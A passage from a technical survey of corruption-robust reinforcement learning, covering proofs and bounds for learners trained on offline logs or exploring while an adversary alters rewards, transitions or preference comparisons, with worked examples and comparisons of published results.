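3. For each record in the current step's batch, add the reward to the estimated value of the next state. Use the robust method to regress these sums on the features.
4. Subtract a *pessimism bonus* from the prediction for each action, and clip the result to the range of possible values.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. This gives the value estimates for the step before, and the algorithm returns to instruction 3.

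The bonus is needed because step 5 favours actions whose value the regression has overestimated. These errors are largest where records are scarce, so the bonus is larger there.

### Where independence and data splitting enter

Independence within a batch ensures that the batch represents each direction in feature space about as well as ν does. The regression guarantees rely on this.

The split keeps the noise in the regression targets averaging to zero. The targets for step 19 contain value estimates for step 20. If both came from the same records, the estimates would be partly fitted to the noise in those records, and the average would no longer be zero. With separate batches, the step-20 estimates are fixed before the algorithm looks at the step-19 batch. Without a split, the proof would have to cover every value function the algorithm might produce, which adds a factor of √d. Splitting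 instead adds a factor that depends on H, since each regression uses only 1/H of the data. Zhang and colleagues regard the split as a device for the proof and say that practical implementations can skip it.

The split must be random and come after the corruption. If the adversary knew the batches in advance, it could put all 200 false records in one of them and corrupt 2 per cent of that batch. With a random split after the corruption, each batch of 10,000 in the example contains about 10 false records, and the chance that any of the 20 batches contains more than 20 is about 2 per cent. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) states the general result that, if the batches are large enough, every batch has at most a fraction 2ε of false records with high probability.

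When the rules differ from step to step, the learner can learn about step 7 only from the records of step 7, and the adversary knows which records to target. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the corrupted fraction is at most ε at each step. Tran and colleagues count corrupted trajectories and use a separate part of the data for each step. If the analyst assigns whole trajectories to the parts at random, the adversary can't target one step.

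The independence argument seems to have a gap when the adversary is sample-adaptive. Zhang and colleagues write it out only for clean data. An adversary that has read the whole log can make the false records in one batch depend on genuine records in another, and the value estimates then depend on those genuine records too. Proving the regression bound for all possible value functions at once should close the gap. That would bring back the factor of √d in the sampling error but probably wouldn't change how the bound depends on ε.

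### A loss that no method can avoid

Zhang and colleagues prove that every method can lose reward of order Hdε. Their argument starts from the *pigeonhole principle*. If 100 state-action pairs share the log, at least one of them accounts for no more than 1 per cent of it, or 2,000 records. The adversary can replace 200 of those records, or 10 per cent. In general, it can corrupt a fraction dε of the rarest pair's records.

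In the first of two possible worlds, one well-recorded pair gives a reward of 1 point with probability 0.05 and no other pair gives any reward. The second world is the same except that the rarest pair gives a reward of 1 point with probability 0.10. In the second world, the log initially contains about 200 rewards for the rarest pair. The adversary changes them all to zero, so the learner sees the same data in both worlds. About half the time there are slightly more than 200 rewards to change, so the theorem holds only with probability at least 1/4.

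A policy that always uses the well-recorded pair loses 0.05 per step in the second world, and one that always uses the rarest pair loses the same amount in the first. Mixing them equally loses 0.025 per step in both, and no other choice has a smaller worst-case loss. The factor H appears because a policy can reach one of these pairs and repeat it for the rest of the episode. If getting there takes three steps, the loss over the remaining 17 is at least 17 × 0.025 = 0.425 points in one of the worlds. For comparison, the best policy in the second world earns 1.7 points.

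A larger log doesn't help, because the number of false records grows with it. A better collection plan doesn't help either, because even if the records are split equally among 100 pairs, each pair gets only 1 per cent of them. With 1,000 pairs, the adversary could replace every record of the rarest pair.

### Why dimension matters here

In robust mean estimation, the damage from corruption need not grow with the dimension. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes a polynomial-time method from 2016 that estimates the mean of d-dimensional Gaussian data, with identity covariance, to within about

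√(d/n) + ε√(ln(1/ε)).

With ε = 0.001, the second term is about 0.0026 whether d is 1 or 100,000.

In that problem every record measures all d coordinates, so false records make up only 0.1 per cent of the data on each coordinate. Small errors in many coordinates can still add up, which is why the geometric median, an older method, can have an error of order ε√d. The newer method relies on the fact that false records that move the mean a long way in some direction also increase the variance in that direction, so an algorithm can look for them there.

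Each record in the log, by contrast, gives information about only one state-action pair. The learner has 100 averages to estimate, and the adversary can use its whole budget on one of them. An error of 0.1 on 1 per cent of the records adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error over the log, but a policy may use that one pair at almost every step.

### The bound with full coverage

Under uniform coverage ξ, R-LSVI needs no bonus. If σ is the size of the noise in the rewards, its suboptimality is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

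√( (σ + H)² H³ poly(d) / (ξ²N) ) + (σ + H) H² ε / ξ,

where poly(d) is some polynomial in d. The first term vanishes as the log grows and the second does not.

The total loss is at most 2H times the largest error in any one-step estimate. By the first regression condition, that error is about (σ + H)ε/ξ, because the targets include future values of up to H. The total loss is therefore at most about H(σ + H)ε/ξ, ignoring the constant. The published bound has one more factor of H, which arises if all the false records land in a single batch. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) obtain a bound without this factor for two-player games, which include the single-learner problem as a special case.

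Since ξ is at most 1/d, the corruption term is at best of order H³dε for Zhang and colleagues and H²dε for Nika and colleagues, if σ is no larger than H. The lower bound is Hdε. All three are linear in d and ε, but the different powers of H make a large practical difference. Ignoring constants, the two upper bounds are 800 and 40 points in the example, where no policy can earn more than 20. The first bound is informative only with fewer than 5 false records, and the second only with fewer than 100.

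Without a bonus, ε appears only in the analysis, so the learner doesn't have to know it here as long as the regression method also works without it. Ordinary least squares does, but Nika and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that both robust methods they use need ε as an input.

### The bound with partial coverage

Most logs don't cover everything. Zhang and colleagues then compare the learned policy with any policy that the log covers reasonably well, whether or not it is the best one. They measure coverage by the *relative condition number*

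κ = sup_w (wᵀΣ̃w) / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ and Σ̃ are the average of φφᵀ, for feature vectors φ, in the clean data and under the comparison policy. In a table, κ is the ratio of visits to data defined earlier.

The part of the bonus that accounts for corruption is, up to a factor of √d and constants,

H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ in the batch with ε added in every direction. The second factor is large when few records resemble the pair in question. The adversary can forge records to make a rare pair look well covered, but this raises the apparent coverage in any direction by at most about ε, which the proof allows for.

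If the bonus exceeds the estimation error everywhere, the learned policy's true value is at least its estimated value. The comparison policy's true value exceeds that estimate by at most twice the total bonus along its path, so errors at state-action pairs it never visits don't matter. Adding up the bonuses gives a corruption term of order H²d√(κε), again if σ is no larger than H.

The √ε comes from the second regression condition, which limits only the average squared error. For a pair with 1 per cent of the records, an average squared error of 0.001 allows an error of √(0.001/0.01), or about 0.32. Yet changing 10 per cent of that pair's rewards between 0 and 1 can move their average by only 0.1. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared their bonus with an earlier one proportional to ε. The earlier bonus was close to the worst possible error when coverage was good but grew rapidly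 as coverage worsened, while theirs was looser but remained bounded.

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues left open whether √ε could be improved to ε under partial coverage. Nika and colleagues made this improvement in 2024 for the case where no feature vector is too short, but their corruption term is H²d³ε instead of H²d^(3/2)√ε. With d = 100, the new term is smaller only when fewer than one record in a million is false.

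### Why the learner then has to know ε

Suppose a log covers 10,000 patients. Ten received a new drug and all recovered, while half of those on the standard drug recovered. If the log is clean, the new drug is better. But the new drug may never work, and an adversary with ε = 0.001 may have changed all ten results.

A method that finds nearly the best policy on every sufficiently large clean log has to choose the new drug here, if the drug keeps its 0.1 per cent share as the log grows. In the second case, that choice loses 0.5 recoveries per patient. Zhang and colleagues use this construction to prove that, under partial coverage, no method can both approach the best policy on clean data and be robust to corruption unless it is told whether the data are corrupted.

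A learner given ε = 0.001 can choose the standard drug. If the log was clean, this choice loses 0.5 per patient, but it doesn't violate the learner's guarantee. The policy of giving the new drug has κ = 1,000, so κε = 1 and the bound is too large to rule out such a loss. A learner given ε = 0 can safely choose the new drug.

Uniform coverage prevents the problem. If each drug had at least 10 per cent of the records, changing 0.1 per cent of the log could move a recovery rate by at most 1 percentage point, so trusting the data would do little harm.

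An upper limit on ε is enough in practice. The corruption term in the bonus grows like √ε, so a limit ten times too high makes that term about three times larger. The limit has to come from outside the log. A learner that can still run experiments can instead give the new drug to more patients.

### Learning from preferences

Mandal and colleagues extend the method to preference data, which contain no rewards. Their algorithm first estimates the rewards by trimming. It keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that best fit its current estimate, refits the estimate to them, and repeats. It then runs R-LSVI with the estimated rewards on a separate part of the data. Trimming uses ε, so the learner must know ε even under uniform coverage.

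With uniform coverage, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε, with an extra factor of about exp(√ln(1/ε)), which is 14 when ε = 0.001.

With partial coverage, many reward functions fit the data, and the algorithm searches for the least favourable one. This search depends on how the best achievable value changes with the rewards, but R-LSVI returns only the value. Estimating the change from small differences between inaccurate values magnifies the error from order √ε to order ε^(1/4), which is 0.18 when ε = 0.001. It also takes on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of R-LSVI, or about 10²¹ in the example. Mandal and colleagues therefore design a replacement for R-LSVI that also estimates the change. The replacement restores the √ε rate and needs only about 1/ε runs, but requires an additional coverage condition.

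Nika and colleagues (2026) find similar rates for several agents with different preferences. The rate is nearly ε with uniform coverage and √ε when the log covers only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it.

### When there are more features than records

All these bounds are uninformative if the number of features, d, is larger than the number of records. Tran and colleagues study the case where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but the learner doesn't know which.

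With uniform coverage, the regression in R-LSVI can be replaced with a sparse robust one. The corruption term is then of order H³s√ε/ξ, where ε is now the fraction of trajectories that are corrupted. Under the same scaling of the features, the term from Zhang and colleagues contains √d·ε in place of s√ε. For s = 5 and d = 10,000, the older term is smaller when ε is below 0.25 per cent. The sparse method has the advantage that its sampling error is small even when d exceeds the number of records.

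Without uniform coverage, the bonus is a problem because it has to exceed the possible error at every state-action pair. Value iteration chooses its policy after computing the estimates, so it favors any pair whose value is overestimated. The error can involve any 2s features, and the bonus has to cover the worst such set for each pair separately.

Suppose each state-action pair has one active feature out of 1,000, the comparison policy visits them all equally often, and s = 5. Any fixed set of ten features contains the active feature at only 1 per cent of the pairs. But every pair's active feature is in some set of ten, so the bonus applies everywhere. Tran and colleagues give a milder example, in which each feature is active half the time and the squared bonus is about twice what a fixed set would require. They show that the standard proof can fail, but they don't prove that the algorithm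 must perform badly.

Tran and colleagues use an *actor-critic* method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Because the policy is fixed before each evaluation, the method needs a pessimistic estimate only of that policy's value at the start of an episode. It uses the parameters that make this value lowest among all those consistent with the robust regressions. The corruption term is of order H³√(κsε) with a regression method that is too slow for large problems, and H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4) with a polynomial-time one. Even with the faster regression, each evaluation includes a sparse optimisation problem for which they know no polynomial-time algorithm. The sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

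### Checks before applying such a bound

1. Could an alteration have influenced a later state or action? If so, these proofs don't apply.
2. Are the clean records independent? Consecutive visits by one patient are not. Taking one record from each episode can fix this if the episodes are independent, but not if the collector changed its policy in response to earlier results. The proof of Ye and colleagues replaces independence with a weaker condition that allows such a collector.
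3. Does ε count records, trajectories or preference pairs, and does the limit also hold within each batch? Check that the split is random and that nobody could edit the log after it.
4. Do known features make both rewards and transitions linear? A table satisfies this automatically. With other features, check for misspecification, which a limit on ε doesn't cover.
5. Does the coverage condition refer to the clean data or the corrupted data? The analyst sees only the corrupted log, where a few forged records can make a missing region look covered.
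6. If coverage is partial, is there an upper limit on ε that doesn't come from the log itself?
7. Is there a regression method that meets the assumed conditions and runs in reasonable time? Check whether it tolerates false features as well as false targets. Tran and colleagues also warn that the 1/N sampling rate assumed by Zhang and colleagues hides a constant that grows as coverage gets worse.
8. Is the bound smaller than the largest possible loss once the actual values of H, d, ε and ξ or κ are filled in?

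## Proving a guarantee for a dataset corrupted during collection

Proofs for logs edited after collection assume that the clean records were independent, but such records never exist if the adversary interferes during collection. In their 2023 paper on the offline setting, Ye and colleagues replace independence with a martingale condition and weight the regression to make it robust to corruption.

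### The condition that replaces independence

Take one step of episode i, where the collector is in state s and takes action a. Let g be a function that assigns a value to each next state, and let y be the reward plus g of the next state. The adversary may have replaced the true Bellman operator 𝔹 with another operator 𝔹ᵢ for this episode. The condition is that, given the current state and action and everything recorded earlier, y averages to (𝔹ᵢg)(s, a). We can then write

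yᵢ = (𝔹g)(sᵢ, aᵢ) + ζᵢ + εᵢ,

where ζᵢ is the gap between the two operators and εᵢ is noise that averages to zero given the past. Suppose a dose truly earns 0.6 on average, an adversary lowers the average to 0.5, and this patient happens to earn 0.7. Then ζᵢ is −0.1 and εᵢ is +0.2.

This applies the compliance condition of Jin and colleagues to the rules in force in each episode, so the collector may still learn from earlier episodes, including corrupted ones.

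The learner's value estimate, computed from the same log, takes the place of g. Zhang and colleagues avoid this dependence by splitting their independent records into batches. Splitting would not help with an adaptive collector, because records in one batch could still depend on records in another. Ye and colleagues instead use a *cover*, a finite list of N functions such that every function the learner might produce is close to one on the list. They prove the bound for each listed function and sum the failure probabilities, which adds a term of order ln N to the bound.

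The cover has two side effects. First, the budget ζ has to hold for whichever listed function the learner ends up near, so the proof needs the safe reading of ζ, which takes the largest gap over all g. Second, the list also has to include the learner's pessimism bonuses, which depend on the data. Ye and colleagues assume this part of the list is not too large and refer to their online paper for conditions under which that holds.

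### Where ordinary least squares falls short

The main idea already appears when an episode has one step. Let zᵢ be the state and action in record i, f\* the true expected reward and f̂ the least-squares estimate, with all predictions between 0 and 1. Write eᵢ = f̂(zᵢ) − f\*(zᵢ) for the error at record i. Expanding the squares gives

Σ eᵢ² = Σ [ (f̂(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (f\*(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² ] + 2 Σ eᵢεᵢ + 2 Σ eᵢζᵢ.

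Call the left side S.

- The bracketed sum is at most zero, because f̂ fits the observed rewards at least as well as any other function in the class, including f\*.
- The noise term is at most of order √(S ln N) with high probability, by a martingale argument and the cover.
- The corruption term is at most 2ζ, because no error eᵢ exceeds 1 and the absolute values of the ζᵢ add up to at most ζ.

Together these give S ≤ c√(S ln N) + 2ζ for some constant c, so S is at most of order ζ + ln N. Its square root, the *confidence radius*, is therefore of order

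√(ζ + ln N).

The learner treats any function within this radius of its estimate as possibly true.

The ζ in this formula is necessary, because an adversary with a budget of 100 can change all 100 rewards of some rarely tried action by 1, which makes S about 100. Because the targeted action is unknown, the learner has to allow a squared error of 100 for every action. For an action with 10,000 records, that permits an error of √(100/10,000) = 0.1, although a budget of 100 could move that action's average by only 0.01.

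### What the weights change

Uncertainty weighting divides each squared error in the regression by a number σᵢ² that is at least 1. The ideal choice is

σᵢ² = max( 1, Uᵢ/α ),

Uᵢ = sup |f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ)| / √( λ + Σⱼ (f(zⱼ) − f′(zⱼ))²/σⱼ² ).

The supremum runs over pairs of functions in the class, and Ye and colleagues set the constant λ to ln N. Uᵢ is large if two functions can agree closely on the log as a whole and still disagree at record i, which means few other records resemble it. The tuning parameter α sets how uncertain a record can be before the learner reduces its weight.

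Now let L be the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ eᵢ²/σᵢ². The expansion works as before, but the corruption term becomes 2 Σ eᵢζᵢ/σᵢ². Since f̂ and f\* are one of the pairs in the supremum, the definition of the weights gives

|eᵢ| / σᵢ² ≤ α√(λ + L)

for every record. The corruption term is therefore at most 2αζ√(λ + L), where previously it was 2ζ. Solving for √L gives a confidence radius of order

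αζ + √(ln N).

With α = √(ln N)/ζ, the radius has the same order as it would without corruption.

The corruption has not disappeared, as a table of separate state-action pairs shows. If we leave out λ, each record of a pair with m records gets weight α²m, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, pairs with at least 100 records keep their full weight, while each record of a pair with 25 gets weight 0.25. All records of one pair have equal weight, so the weighted average for that pair equals the ordinary average. The improvement in a table is entirely in the error that the learner has to allow for, which becomes about the larger of

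√(ln N / m) and ζ/m.

The adversary could move the average by up to ζ/m. Ordinary regression required an allowance of about √(ζ/m), which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the example above.

When pairs share features, the weights change the estimates because a record of a rare pair then has less influence on predictions for other pairs. But the weights don't identify false records, because they depend only on states and actions. A genuine record of a rare treatment loses as much weight as a record with a forged reward for the same treatment.

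### Setting the weights in a finished log

Ye and colleagues first used these weights for general function classes in their paper on online learning, where a learner sets them one at a time. In round t, the learner computes the weight by comparing the new record with the earlier ones, whose weights are already final. In a finished log, the method compares each record with the whole log, so every weight depends on all the others.

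The offline paper solves this by iteration:

1. Set every σᵢ² to 1.
2. Recompute all of them from the formula, using the previous values on the right-hand side.
3. Stop when no σᵢ² has more than doubled in the latest pass. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The values can only rise, because a larger σⱼ² makes the denominator of Uᵢ smaller. They cannot exceed the larger of 1 and 1/(α√λ), so they converge and the loop ends. For a pair with four records and α = 0.1, again without λ, σᵢ² goes from 1 to 5, 11.2 and 16.7. The loop stops there because the last step less than doubled the value, although the exact solution is 25. The proof only requires each σᵢ² to be within a factor of two of what the formula gives, and this approximation increases the radius by a constant factor.

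One step of the argument seems to need more than the stated condition. A martingale argument requires each weight to be fixed before the noise in its record is drawn, but here the weight also depends on states and actions recorded later. If a doctor sees a lucky result from some dose and then prescribes it more often, the lucky record gains weight because of its own noise. A history-adaptive adversary could create the same dependence by diverting later patients. This problem doesn't arise when episodes are independent. When they aren't, a natural fix is to set the weights in the order of collection, as in the online method. In the tabular case, this reduces the total weight of a rare state-action pair to roughly a quarter, so the rates should still hold. The fix requires a log that preserves the order of its episodes.

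### From one step to a whole episode

The full algorithm works backwards from the last step, as robust least-squares value iteration does. At each step it computes the weights, runs the weighted regression and subtracts a bonus equal to the confidence radius times the uncertainty of the state-action pair. If the radius is large enough at every step, the learned policy's value is below the best policy's by at most twice the total bonus along the best policy's path.

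The regression also needs a *complete* function class, meaning one that contains the result of applying the true Bellman operator to any next-step value function. Linear processes satisfy this condition, but for a neural network it is an assumption that is hard to check.

Coverage enters through a constant, here called q. It is the largest number such that, for any two functions in the class, the mean squared difference over the log is at least q times their largest squared difference anywhere. In a table, q is the share of records belonging to the rarest pair at a step, so it is at most 1/d for d pairs. The suboptimality is then of order

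H √( ln N / (nq) ) + ζ/(nq),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of episodes and a whole episode earns at most 1. For a linear process with q of order 1/d, this becomes

H d^(3/2)/√n + ζd/n.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the order of the corruption term, even when given ζ. They adapt an example from Zhang and colleagues in which the adversary erases the rewards of the rarest pair. They describe the adversary as editing a dataset after it is generated, but the timing makes no difference because the adversary changes only rewards and the collector picks actions uniformly at random.

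The algorithm needs ζ to set α. When ζ is unknown, the paper suggests setting α to about 1/√n, based on results for online learning. This should keep the error at the same order as with clean data, as long as ζ is at most about √n. It has the drawback described earlier for unknown ε, since the learner would reject a rarely tried treatment even if its good results were genuine.

### Comparing the bound with the one for edited logs

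Ye and colleagues convert the earlier after-collection bound to their own units and get √ζ·d/√n. With ζ = 100, n = 10,000 and d = 10,

ζd/n = 100 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.1,

√ζ·d/√n = 10 × 10 / 100 = 1,

ignoring constants and horizon factors. Since an episode earns at most 1, the converted bound is uninformative here.

The tenfold difference arises partly because the two bounds rest on different assumptions. The square root comes from Zhang and colleagues' bound for partial coverage, whereas the form ζd/n assumes that the log covers every direction well. Under uniform coverage, their bound is also linear in ε, and the same conversion gives 0.1. Tran and colleagues list the two papers at the same rate under uniform coverage.

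The new proof improves the rate when coverage is partial. A more general version of the theorem replaces 1/q with a coefficient that depends only on the states and actions the best policy visits. In the tabular case, the corruption term is then ζ times the average of 1/m over those visits, which is still linear in ζ. For other function classes, the coefficient contains the weights, which Ye and colleagues remove only by assuming that q is positive.

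Sampling error can matter more than either corruption term. In the same example, the sampling term H d^(3/2)/√n is 0.32 with one step per episode and 6.3 with 20 steps. Reducing it to 0.1 with 20 steps would take about 40 million episodes. The advantage of the linear rate is therefore noticeable only when the log is very large or the actual sampling error is far below its bound.

The two results also cover different adversaries. The argument for weighted regression extends to an adversary who edits only rewards and next states after collection, provided that ζ counts the actual changes instead of gaps between averages. The argument still holds because the original noise remains in the data and the bound on the corruption term applies however the adversary chose the changes. The proof doesn't cover an adversary who also rewrites states and actions, as Zhang and colleagues allow, because that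 adversary can manipulate the weights.

### Coverage that the adversary has destroyed

Lost coverage doesn't count towards ζ. It makes q smaller instead, because the theorem measures q on the log that the collector actually produced.

Suppose that only the move from 4 to 5 in the corridor earns a reward. If the adversary sends the collector back in every run, the log contains no move from 3 or 4, so q is zero and the bound is infinite. An infinite bound is correct here because the log contains no evidence that the reward exists.

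The budget an adversary needs to destroy coverage depends on the collector. If the collector follows a fixed policy, each unit of budget removes at most about one visit to any given position at any given step, because diverting a run to a different state with certainty uses one unit. Diverting 10 of 100 runs raises ζ/m at position 3 only from 10/100 to 10/90. Diverting all 100 runs uses 100 units, and ζ/m is then 1 even if m is the clean count of visits. With a fixed policy, an analyst who calculates coverage from the collector's normal behaviour would therefore make only a small mistake, as long as the bound is informative at all.

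A collector that learns is much more vulnerable. Suppose it gives up on the far end after ten runs without a reward, and from then on turns back at position 2. By changing ten rewards from 1 to 0, the adversary keeps the other 9,990 of 10,000 runs from passing that point. The log then has only ten records of the final move, all of them false, so ζ/m is 1. With five positions and two moves, d is 10, so ζd/n is only 10 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.01. That value would be valid only if every pair of position and move had about a tenth of the records at each step.

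The choice of g also matters here. If an analyst computes ζ with the learner's own value estimates, ζ can be zero even when the adversary sends every run back. The learner never receives a reward, so it values positions 1 and 3 both at zero, and the gap between them is zero. Taking the largest gap over all g avoids this.

An analyst can estimate q, unlike ζ, from the log because the adversary in this model cannot forge coverage as an editor can.

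### Learning the transition rules instead

*Model-based* methods estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them. Ye and colleagues (2024) extend uncertainty weighting to these methods, assuming that the rewards are known. The learner scores each candidate model by a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the observed next states. It keeps every model whose score is close to the best, then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. This removes the completeness assumption, but the true model must be among the candidates.

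A score based on logarithms, unlike one based on squared errors, can fall to minus infinity because of a single record. This happens to the true model if it gives some next state probability zero and the adversary makes that state occur once, and the learner then discards the true model. Ye and colleagues therefore exclude diversions to impossible next states. They also assume that every candidate's probability for any next state is within a factor B of the true one, which limits one record's effect on the comparison to about ln B.

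Their budget C counts relative changes in probability. For each visited state and action, they take the largest value of

| corrupted probability / true probability − 1 |

over the possible next states, and C limits the sum of these values over all episodes at each step. Raising the chance of a relapse from 50 to 52 per cent costs 0.04, while raising it from 1 to 3 per cent costs 2. The Bellman gap is at most 0.02 in both cases.

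Under this measure, forcing a rare event uses much more of the budget than forcing a common one. Suppose the corridor's true rules let the collector slip back from 2 to 1 once in 1,000 attempts. An adversary that makes the slip certain in a single episode then uses 1,000 − 1 = 999 of the budget, compared with at most 1 under the Bellman gap. The corruption term is HC/(nq), where q is a similar coverage constant. For n = 10,000 and q = 1/10, that one diversion makes the term about H. The count of 999 probably overstates the harm, because a single record can change the scores by only about ln B, or about 7 if B is 1,000.

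Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of order C/(nq), so the upper bound is within a factor of H of the best possible. The offline theorem assumes the collector gathers trajectories independently, which rules out a collector that learns between episodes.

### What each proof assumes

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues, 2023 | Ye and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When corruption enters | After collection | During collection | During collection |
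| Condition on the data | Independent clean records | Noise averages to zero given the past | Independently collected trajectories |
| Data splitting | Random, one batch per step | None; a cover of the value functions | None; a finite list or cover of models |
| Function class | Linear, with known features | Complete under the Bellman operator | Contains the true transition model |
| Coverage | Of the clean data, uniform or partial | Of the collected data | Of the collected data |
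| Budget | Fraction ε of records | Total Bellman gap ζ | Relative change in probabilities, C at each step |
| Does the learner need the budget? | Only with partial coverage, if the regression method works without it | Yes, to set α | Yes, to set α |
| Corruption term | Order ε with uniform coverage, √ε with partial | ζ/(nq) | HC/(nq) |
| Largest total reward | H | 1 | 1 |

The first column uses different units from the other two, so the corruption terms can be compared only after converting both the budget and the rewards.

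### What the experiments corrupted

The theory of Ye and colleagues concerns corruption during collection, but in their experiments they corrupt finished datasets. They start with logs of three simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of offline benchmarks, and alter the reward or the next state in a randomly chosen 10 to 30 per cent of the records before training. Because they make these changes after collection, no collector receives a false reward or next state.

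The timing of reward corruption matters only if the collector was learning. Two of the three datasets are "medium-replay" logs, which record an agent during its own training, so false rewards during collection could have changed what the agent did next. The timing of next-state corruption matters even if the collector was not learning, because diverting the agent to a different state during collection would also have changed the rest of the episode.

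The tested method is also a simplification. It trains ten neural networks to predict future reward, uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty, and computes the weights without the repeated passes. Across three robots and four kinds of attack, it scored an average of 2,212.8, compared with 1,083.6 for the same method without weights. The paper reports this as a 104 per cent improvement, which is evidence about robustness to edited logs.

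The improvement also varies widely between tasks. Calculated from the published scores, it is 195 per cent for the Halfcheetah robot, 81 per cent for Walker2d and 29 per cent for Hopper. Halfcheetah has the highest scores and accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The researchers also tuned the strength of the weighting separately for each robot and attack, choosing from five values. Someone with only a corrupted log and no clean simulator could not tune it by running the resulting policies.

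Ye and colleagues' 2024 paper is theoretical and leaves practical algorithms to future work. More recent experiments still mostly alter stored data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports gains on D4RL logs with random and adversarial corruption. Work by He and colleagues comes closer to corruption during collection, because their agent keeps acting while it trains on altered data, so a false record can influence its later choices. But they add noise to records drawn from storage, so the corruption never changes the state of the environment directly.

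## Proving a guarantee for a learner that explores under corruption

A learner that collects its own data can go back and check a suspicious result, which is impossible with a finished log. But false data influence what it explores next, so corruption at the start of a run can reduce its reward until the end.

Suppose each episode begins with a choice between two corridors. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right one leads to a room with a reward of 0.9. A learner tries each corridor 100 times and then commits to the one with the higher average reward. If an adversary diverts 50 of the trips down the right corridor into a dead end with no reward, that corridor averages 0.45 and the learner commits to the left one. Over a million episodes, it collects about 400,000 less reward than if it had always gone right, even though the adversary corrupted nothing after the first 200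 episodes.

Most learners with good guarantees commit more gradually. An *optimistic* learner scores each option by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks each time the option is tried, and picks the option with the highest score. With a bonus of √(ln T / N) after N tries and T = 1,000,000 episodes, an option that has never given a reward scores below 0.5 after 56 tries. The learner then stops going right, so an adversary who diverts every trip to the right can hide the room by corrupting at most 56 episodes.

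### Why random elimination fails in long episodes

In bandits, a common remedy is to choose at random among all the actions that might still be the best, so that each of them keeps getting new data. Lykouris and colleagues, in their paper on episodic learning, show that this approach can fail badly when an episode has many steps, even without corruption.

In the combination lock example, the learner chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. One action leads to the next step, and the other ends any chance of a reward. Only the full correct sequence earns a reward of 1. Random choices open the lock about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or roughly once in a million. Until the learner has seen the reward, it can't rule out any action, because a lock with no reward, where all actions are equally good, would produce the same data. With A actions and H steps, the expected loss over K episodes is at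 least K/8 for any K up to Aᴴ/4, which is 262,144 here.

An optimistic learner handles the lock well because it deliberately returns to the furthest step it knows how to reach and tries something new there. A robust method for long episodes therefore needs some optimism, even though the adversary exploits it.

### Robust learners that supervise fast ones

Lykouris and colleagues adapt the parallel design of the earlier bandit method, using about log₂ T optimistic learners, called *layers*. Layer ℓ adds each episode to its own dataset with probability at most about 2^(−ℓ). If 100 of 10,000 episodes are corrupted, layer 1 receives most of the corrupted ones. On average, layer 7 receives at most about 78 episodes, of which fewer than one is corrupted.

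Before each episode, the layers plan in order, starting with the most robust. Each layer computes an upper and a lower estimate of every action's value, and drops any action whose upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate. It passes the remaining actions to the next faster layer, which must choose from them. If corruption makes a fast layer's estimates wrongly favor the left corridor, a more robust layer will eventually drop that corridor from the actions it passes on.

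The learner faces two problems that don't arise in bandits. First, a misled fast layer may spend its time in states that the robust layers never visit, which leaves the robust layers without the data to correct it. At every step, the method therefore has a small probability of handing the rest of the episode to a more robust layer. Second, the robust layers receive few episodes, so they are slow to rule anything out from their own data. Each layer therefore makes a second estimate from all the data, with a margin widened by about 2^ℓ H²/N for N visits, and uses whichever estimate is tighter.

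Up to logarithms and powers of H, the regret is at most

(C + 1) × ( min{ √(SAT), G } + SA(C + S) ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps and C the number of corrupted episodes. G measures how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones, and is small when the best actions are clearly better. The method doesn't need to know C.

C multiplies the clean regret because the first layer that can tolerate C corrupted episodes receives only about one in every C episodes. That layer therefore takes about C times as long to learn which actions to remove, and the faster layers may lose reward throughout that time.

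### Treating the unknown budget as a choice among models

For processes with a table of states, Wei and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √T + C, in which corruption adds to the √T term instead of multiplying it. Here T now counts episodes, and C is the sum of worst-case Bellman gaps called Cᵃ above. They list the older bound of Lykouris and colleagues, simplified in the same way, as (1 + C)√T + C². With a million episodes and C = 100, the newer bound is 1,100 and the older one is 111,000. With C = 2,000, the newer bound is 3,000, while the older one exceeds the largest possible regret.

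The method starts from a learner that works well when given an upper limit on the corruption. It runs several copies with different assumed limits and picks one at random for each episode. In a run of a million episodes, the assumed limits could be 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the true corruption is 3,000, the third copy is exposed to only about 375 of it, because it runs in about 1/8 of the episodes. It can therefore use a tolerance of 4,096/8 = 512, plus a margin for chance variation. The other copies need about the same tolerance, so including very cautious assumptions worsens performance only slightly.

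To detect a wrong assumption, the method divides each copy's total reward by the probability of picking that copy. This estimates what the copy would have earned if it had acted in every episode. If a less cautious copy trails a more cautious one by more than its guarantee and chance allow, the smallest assumed limit is almost certainly too low, and the method restarts without that limit. A misled copy that earns nearly as much as the others doesn't cause a restart, but it also isn't losing much reward.

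The outer method doesn't need to know the true budget because it supplies guesses to the copies. This works only because the adversary is weak and commits to its corruption before the outer method randomly picks a copy. A strong adversary could save its budget for episodes in which a cautious copy acts, exposing that copy to far more than its expected share of the corruption.

A more elaborate version has regret of order min{1/Δ, √T} + C, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. It picks the policy that one copy uses most often as a candidate, then repeatedly compares it with a learner that can use any policy except the candidate. The guarantee holds only if the best policy is unique. Wei and colleagues left open whether the smaller quantity G could replace 1/Δ.

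### Uncertainty weights for a learner that explores

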